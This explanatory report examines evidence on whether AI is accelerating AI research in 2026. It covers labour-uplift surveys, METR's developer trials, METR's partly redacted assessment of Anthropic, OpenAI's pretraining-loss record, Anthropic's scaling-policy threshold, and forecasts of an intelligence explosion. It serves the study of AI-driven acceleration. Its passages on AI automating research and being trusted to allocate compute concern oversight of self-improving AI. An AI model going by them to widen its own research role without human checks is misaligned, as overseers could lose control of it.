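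Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives another reason to doubt that the 4 measures labour uplift. It said that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one Anthropic observed. If the observed uplift was 4, doubling the pace would take about 40, but Greenblatt calculates that 5.3 would be enough. Either Anthropic thinks labour matters far less to progress than he does, or the poll measured something other than labour uplift.

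METR has made a similar criticism. In its May 2026 survey report, it guessed that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, including ones they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, and so give answers that are too high. The March poll was worded to rule this out, but respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording. METR had also reviewed an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6. It objected to the sample of fewer than 20 people, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

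In its own survey between February and April, METR asked 349 technical workers separately about how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect this gap if people use some of the time they save on less important things.

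Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their speed in the past. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also include too many enthusiasts. But few respondents had access to Anthropic's internal models, and the company's researchers may have gained more.

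### METR's trials of developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is now a poor guide to what AI can do, because coding agents are much better and people have learned to use them. But the developers' mistake still matters for anyone who relies on surveys. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the respondents weren't necessarily wrong, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution.

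METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

By then, many developers disliked working without AI so much that some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

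A trial could miss much of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where AI saves the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The overall saving is 26%, but if the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Many developers turned down paid work on tasks of their own choosing because they were reluctant to work without AI, which supports the first conclusion.

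METR (2026) then tried a cheaper method. It collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long the successful work would have taken an experienced engineer. It compared this estimate with the time the staff had spent, counting each ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. By this measure, the staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast.

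METR treats these numbers as rough upper limits on uplift. They leave out everything people did without Claude Code, and the language model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's own. They also include work that nobody would otherwise have done, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample from one employee. The person with the largest gain ran more than two agents at once on average. In METR's earlier trials, developers did one task at a time, so those trials may have missed part of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

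### OpenAI's research staff

OpenAI reported in September that it uses 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in its own research. The figure measures only how long the agents ran, although Kahn treated it as "research output". An agent that runs for eight hours and makes no progress counts as one agent-workday, the same as one that fixes a serious bug. The ratio therefore shows how heavily OpenAI uses agents but gives little idea of how much they contribute.

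The number of experiments per active experimenter is a closer measure of research output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of compute had grown a lot, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. Experiments also differ in value, and agents make it easier to run ones that nobody would have bothered with otherwise.

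Agents have also made researchers less dependent on one another. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. When an agent answers a question, it may save time for both the person asking and the colleague who would otherwise have answered. Code counts and estimates of one person's speed could easily miss this. OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments.

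*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) interprets charts in OpenAI's November update as showing that researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is one pseudonymous reader's interpretation of a few charts. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that AI made researchers only slightly more productive, because a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however productive researchers became.

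### Measuring labour uplift

A claim about labour uplift has to compare everything researchers achieve with AI to what the same people would have achieved without it. Code volume, agent running time and AI's share of the work can support such a claim only when combined with other information, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they need.

Epoch AI has tried to improve on counting lines of code. Three language models estimate how many hours of work each proposed code change represents, and Epoch AI uses the median. Wordy code should inflate this measure less than it inflates a line count. But a dashboard that nobody needs still counts for as many hours as an important experiment that took as long to program.

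Carefully worded questions about value come closest to measuring labour uplift directly, even though people often judge their own speed poorly. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, since they may judge the benefit more accurately than the people using the tools. It also suggests asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. The prospect of losing access would give people a reason to answer carefully, and managers could see how much less people achieved without it. In METR's survey, the median participant said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to give up any pay.

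A labour uplift of about 1.5 to 2.5 at Anthropic in spring 2026 is more believable than one of 4. Greenblatt's guess is at the bottom of that range and Kwa's estimate is at the top, and METR's survey of outsiders gives similar figures for uplift in value. The 45-fold rise in code suggests uplift grew over the summer, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much.

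## Whether AI progress has already sped up, and how much of it is due to AI

A labour uplift of 1.5 to 2.5, the most believable range for Anthropic in spring 2026, would speed up the company's overall progress only a little. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling labour makes software improve about 1.4 times as fast. But models also improve because companies train them with more compute, which a labour uplift doesn't increase. If, as in the earlier example, software becomes four times as efficient each year while training compute triples, a labour uplift of 2 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and the range of 1.5 to 2.5 gives 1.1 to 1.3.

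Yet METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Either AI's help grew a great deal over the summer, or something besides AI contributed, or the measured acceleration is too high.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

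The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
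| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. If the change is real and each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the public index, effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows almost ninetyfold.

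The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one version of the analysis. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 better shows how much the result depends on METR's choices, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably misleading. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own models may be the better guide.

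METR's conclusion also applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and usually a checkable answer, such as fixing a bug so that a test passes. It doesn't cover deciding which product to build, choosing a research direction, or handling a client whose wishes keep changing. METR considers the link between these scores and wider abilities uncertain. Anthropic's models are also nearing the top of many benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks less useful for measuring further progress.

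METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, an 80% share of the increase means AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably also contributed in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

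METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The 80% therefore doesn't mean that AI does the most important research alone, and most of AI's contribution so far must come from making human researchers faster.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

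Anthropic's reason is believable. If research speed matters as much as its leaders say, a rival would gain a lot from knowing which methods had worked and how well. But with those details redacted, outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because the public AECI scores show how fast the models improved but not why.

The hidden evidence isn't conclusive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A reader of the full version would know more about the causes but might still reject the 80%.

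*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, according to Bot Mutiny. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

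### The Mythos jump

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. Todd considered four explanations for this in the spring: a fluke or catching up with rivals, extra training compute, a general improvement in agentic skills, and AI help for the researchers. Only AI help for the researchers would be evidence of a feedback loop.

A single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one year an unusually good model adds another 12. That year's gain is 27 points, 1.8 times the usual amount, even though progress before and after the jump was no faster than normal.

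Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this explanation. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and after Mythos these kept rising faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

The internal scores add less evidence than one would expect from their number. dprkay points out that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and takes them to be other versions of the same pretrained models. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the new speed. dprkay thinks the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, which is a smaller speedup than METR's main estimate.

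### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

The public version of the index shows an earlier acceleration that AI assistance probably didn't cause. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three measures, including the ECI, gave strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering.

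The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, breaks the public trend down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled in speed once, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, with Anthropic starting large-scale reasoning training later.

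This would fit METR's finding that training compute was not the cause, because a better training method can speed up progress without extra compute. It would also fit METR's lower estimate for all developers. One reason METR gives that its estimate could be too high is that the historical rate of progress may have been unusually slow, as it would have been at a company that was late to reasoning training.

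Both explanations can be partly true. METR thinks that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration, so the main disagreement is about 2026. If reasoning training were the whole cause, progress should have settled at a new steady speed, whereas if AI assistance were the cause, one might expect progress to keep speeding up as the models improved. nostalgebraist sees roughly straight lines after both breaks, which favours reasoning training, but the data are sparse and a year is a short time. Growing AI assistance could also produce a straight line if ideas were getting harder to find at the same time.

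### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra accepts the assessment's main conclusions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

The argument starts from effective compute, which in the earlier example grows 12-fold a year (3-fold from training compute and 4-fold from software). Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 12 × 12 = 144-fold. Training compute still grows only 3-fold, so software has to supply the other 48-fold:

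necessary speed-up in software progress = ln 48 / ln 4 ≈ 2.8

Cotra's own assumptions give roughly 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

The next step uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with labour and experiment compute weighted equally. If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster than before, software progress rises with the square root of labour. The necessary labour uplift is then the square of the speed-up:

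necessary labour uplift = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI made much difference, Anthropic kept up its pace by hiring people and adding compute. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, but the human workforce can't grow much faster than it used to, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary uplift may have reached about 10, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

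Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. That is an enormous uplift to claim, far above what was believable for Anthropic a few months earlier.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, according to Cotra. This is weak evidence, since people in the earlier surveys and trials often overestimated how much AI helped them. The uplift required also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. For software progress to be 2.8 times as fast, the uplift must be 6.5 if that weight is 0.55 and 22 if it is one third, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double overall progress, while Greenblatt's figure, in his post for Redwood Research, was 5.3.

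### How much of the credit belongs to research compute

Cotra's second step assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses Greenblatt's version of the formula:

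software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour three times as productive, researchers have three times as many experiments ready to run, so an extra chip is worth 3^0.55, or 1.8 times, as much as before. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the company should keep adding them until its research compute has also tripled.

| Change | Effect on software progress |
|---|---|
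| Labour becomes 3 times as productive | 3^0.55 = 1.83 times |
| Research compute triples | 3^0.45 = 1.64 times |
| Both | 3 times |

The effects of AI and compute multiply, so the exponents give each input's share of the credit, 55% for AI and 45% for compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, divides the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI into 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

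METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because experiments can use more compute even if the main training runs don't. Some interviews support Tadepalli's view. One researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" to see which worked. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

Anthropic may not have been able to triple its research compute cheaply. It would have had to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers, so each extra chip might have cost more than the last. Tadepalli accepts this, but calculates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If Anthropic was instead slow to move chips, the same 80% would require it to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe because dividing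 up compute is a central decision for the company.

Spending figures give him limited support. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's third-quarter bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Steady fourfold growth would be part of the old trend and wouldn't explain an acceleration, but spending has recently grown faster than that. The third-quarter figure is about 2.2 times the average for the first two quarters, compared with about 1.7 times if spending had grown fourfold per year. However, the total includes the cost of serving a rapidly growing number of customers, and chips that arrived in the third quarter had little time to improve the models METR studied.

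Another reply questions what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added research compute because AI had made it more valuable, then without AI it would have added neither the labour nor the extra chips, so AI would be responsible for all of the threefold gain in the example. But if a regulator had capped research compute, the gain would have been 1.83-fold. Tadepalli's 44% is more useful for judging such a cap, which he favours, and METR's 80% is closer to an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

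Tadepalli's argument also makes the doubling easier to reconcile with the earlier estimates of labour uplift. If research compute grew in step with labour, an uplift of 2.8 would be enough for the necessary 2.8-fold speed-up in software, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 for the spring, so Anthropic would then have needed only a moderate improvement over the summer, not a leap to 10.

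### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's evidence looks more dramatic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models over four years. Loss measures a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same error on another scale.

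*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A year of progress at the old rate raised the probability that a model typically gave to the right continuation by about 2%, compared with about 17% at the new rate.

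The estimate of a sevenfold acceleration is sensitive to error in the old rate of improvement, because it divides by that rate, which was very low. OpenAI's pretraining had improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If loss had really been falling by 0.04 a year, the acceleration would be about fourfold.

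The earlier rate of progress may have been low because OpenAI had trouble with pretraining. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed for two years to scale it up and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says METR should have discussed this explanation and that anyone proposing another has to show why this one is wrong.

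A company in this position could show a striking acceleration without discovering anything faster. Say its researchers find enough improvements to cut loss by 0.06 a year, but none of them reach a finished model for two years. If the company has applied everything it has found by the end of the next six months, loss is flat for two years and then falls by 0.15 in half a year. Afterwards, loss would go back to falling by 0.06 a year, so a fast rate that lasted through 2027 would be hard to explain in this way.

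The measurement may also contain errors. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small, and according to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the early progress and made the later acceleration look larger. It wouldn't explain the large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

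### Why loss and capability move at different speeds

Sevenfold faster progress in loss doesn't imply the same speedup in capability, mainly because pretraining is only one source of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. That 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress at the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

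Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year, 2 from pretraining and 12 from reinforcement learning. If pretraining's contribution becomes seven times as large and reinforcement learning's stays the same, the yearly gain is 14 + 12 = 26 points, so overall progress is only 1.9 times as fast. If researchers had moved from reinforcement learning to pretraining and reinforcement learning's 12 points disappeared, the yearly gain would still be 14 points, and overall progress wouldn't have sped up. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real split.

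The gain in capability from a given fall in loss varies. A small fall might let a model complete a long task because it no longer makes a mistake in the middle, while a larger fall might bring no visible change. Equal falls also tend to require larger multiples of effective compute as models improve. A sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss could therefore involve more than a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining and still have a much smaller effect on what models can do.

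So far, public capability measures, including the ECI and METR's own index, MCI, don't show a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that the two indexes don't break trend when loss does because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens as they work, which affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") describes this explanation. METR presents it as a hypothesis and says the note proposing it had less review than its usual research.

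Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a pretrained model will be, but sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal to use it to limit progress. Companies might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Loss has the same problem as a measure of acceleration, because a company can make faster progress on whichever part of training it focuses on more.

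### Counting discoveries

Another approach is to count discoveries by people and AI systems. In an August 2026 note in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. The records end in August, so they don't include the mathematical proofs of that autumn.

Discoveries are closer to what people want from AI than benchmark scores are, but they are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Even when models improve at a steady rate, the number of discoveries will jump if one model becomes just good enough to solve a large group of open problems, and it may fall again once models have solved the problems within reach. A burst of proofs is therefore strong evidence of what AI can now do, but weaker evidence that the next model will arrive sooner.

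Cheaper training methods are an exception, because discovering more of them does speed up AI progress. But companies keep many of their best methods secret, so public records probably omit the most important ones.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

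Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

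METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has.

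There is a reasonable case that the acceleration described in the policy hasn't happened. METR's comparison uses an average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the policy covers overall capabilities. If the figure for all developers is the better guide, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. Tadepalli's argument is also relevant because the policy excludes acceleration caused by extra compute. By his figures, AI is the largest single cause of the acceleration but accounts for less than half of it.

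The wording makes it hard for Anthropic to keep saying for long that it hasn't reached the threshold, though, because it only has to expect a doubling of which AI is a plausible cause. METR's central estimate is about 2, and its best guess of AI's share is 80%, so both conditions look more likely than not to be met. Anthropic already says it may imminently reach the threshold, which is close to saying that it expects to.

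## Why forecasts of automated research disagree and what data would narrow them

Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR's team was unsure how much the company's progress had sped up. Forecasters have a harder job because they must predict what happens when AI does far more of the research than it does now. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because they answer different questions. Someone can expect AI to do all AI research by 2028 without expecting research to go much faster, or expect much faster research without expecting the rest of the economy to change soon.

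### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes in full the 25 interviews that Field drew on, which took place in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked people from frontier companies, universities and a few other organisations whether AI would automate AI research, what might prevent it and how dangerous it would be. They didn't ask for probabilities. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. Interviewees mentioned compute more often than any other possible limit.

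Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out to be wrong. Sceptics said that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some company researchers acknowledged that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which could produce the same split even if neither side had better evidence.

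Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in automated research than those who didn't. The 80% of participants who see it as an urgent risk therefore can't be taken as the share among AI researchers in general.

Toner and colleagues had found a similar division at their July 2025 workshop, which included people from companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The group did not agree on which was more likely, but broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

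Clark, of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI R&D without human involvement by the end of 2028. This is one person's judgement about autonomy rather than speed. Lambert could accept it and still expect automation mainly to keep progress going as further progress becomes more expensive.

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study with more exact questions. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events in many fields) to estimate the probability of rapid acceleration from automated R&D, and of large effects on society, given several hypothetical evaluation results. One or two people can shift the median of such small groups, but the method can separate disagreement about what the evaluations will find from disagreement about what the results would imply.

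The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

All three dates look late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the best model reached 80% success on tasks of about 70 minutes. Reaching eight hours takes 2.8 more doublings, which would happen around the end of 2026 if task length keeps doubling every three months. The experts' date implies a doubling time of about a year and a half, so they must have expected the trend to slow sharply.

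People disagree much less about hardware. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for the capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 range only from 83 gigawatts (the public) to 92 (the experts).

### How earlier forecasts have done

AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts dates on the feedback loop. In it, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Algorithmic progress covers only software, so the right comparison is with software estimates. If labour and compute matter equally, a labour uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 in spring 2026 made Anthropic's software progress 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. The scenario was therefore about right for the spring, or slightly too fast. Cotra's estimate for the autumn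 is 2 to 3 times, which would put the scenario roughly on schedule if METR is right about Anthropic's acceleration.

The AI 2027 scenario was too slow on mathematics. For 2026 it describes AI that automates coding, but nothing like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It may be too fast on its next big milestone, a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Its *Timelines Forecast* counts a task as done only if AI finishes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would. In OpenAI's figures from November, agents failed more than half of research tasks that last two to four hours. Those tasks involve more than coding, but four months is a short time to close the gap.

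Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. That forecast fits the spring of 2026 well, since the same range of labour uplift made overall progress 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. It looks too low for the autumn if METR's best guesses are right, since AI alone would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. At the low end of METR's analyses, the forecast would be slightly too high.

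Epoch AI's survey of forecasts of AI progress in 2025 did not show whose timelines to trust. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the survey concerned benchmarks, and two people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what AI with those scores will be able to change.

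### Why early evidence settles so little

Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation might go. In all of them, AI does more and more of today's research work, and progress may speed up at first.

| Theory | What happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over all the work, and each improvement speeds up the next | AI does nearly all the work, but progress slows |
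| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more of the work, but improvements become too hard to find | Progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't do some of the tasks, and these hold back the rest | AI learns to do those tasks |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over existing tasks, and people move to new ones that it can't do | People run out of useful work |

Most of the evidence in the last column will arrive late. If one forecaster thinks automation will stop at 90% and another thinks it will reach 100%, every measurement up to 90% will fit both forecasts.

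Surprising evidence may not settle the argument either. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

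No field has ever had fully automated research, so history is little help in predicting its effects. Forecasters have to assume that r, the returns to research effort, will be the same for millions of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips as it was for human researchers with a growing supply. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so when r is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can reverse the forecast.

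Automation also arrives gradually, alongside new chips, new staff and better training methods, so there is no clear before and after to compare. Comparisons with unaided researchers are getting harder too, because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

AI companies have the best data and commercial reasons to keep it secret, as METR's redacted assessment showed. Ball warned in February that outsiders might not notice a faster pace of research. They see a new model every few months and can't easily tell whether a big improvement came from faster research or from one good idea. Customers may see no improvement if last year's model could already do their work.

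Companies may also keep their best models for themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, four expected companies to release them, and six thought it would depend. So far the last six look closest to right, since Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview but outsiders can use Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

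### Whether AI still needs people

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects. Several could help distinguish the four theories, though none is enough by itself.

One way to narrow the disagreement is to give the same research tasks to people, to AI, and to people and AI working together. If the mixed teams do better than AI alone, people are still contributing something. That result shows that human oversight still helps only if the people mainly check the AI's work rather than do separate parts of the task. These trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and tasks short enough for a trial leave out much of what makes research hard.

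Another measure would use software to record how researchers spend their time. This could test the expanding pie theory, but only if the company keeps updating its list of tasks. If AI took over everything researchers did in 2025, and they now spent all their time on work that didn't exist then, research would be 100% automated by the 2025 list but perhaps only half automated by a current one. Anthropic sampled its tasks from July records, so its 26% is a share of recent work. It would need to draw a new sample for each measurement and publish how the tasks had changed.

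The number of researchers and the share of R&D spending that goes to compute are much easier to report. If headcount fell and research did not slow down, that would be strong evidence of automation. The spending share is easier to misread because it can rise without any automation. For example, if a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on salaries, then triples its compute spending and hires nobody, compute's share rises from 67% to 86%.

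The list also includes which decisions AI takes part in, such as choosing which training runs to start, and which actions it may take without human approval. Changes in these would be some of the best evidence about AI's research judgement. A company that lets AI allocate a large share of its chips presumably trusts its choices, even if the AI writes little when making them. Toner and colleagues similarly suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI with how much goes to those designed mainly by people.

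### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues listed the data they would need to estimate the strength of the loop. They want to know how companies divide their R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They found no data on the last of these.

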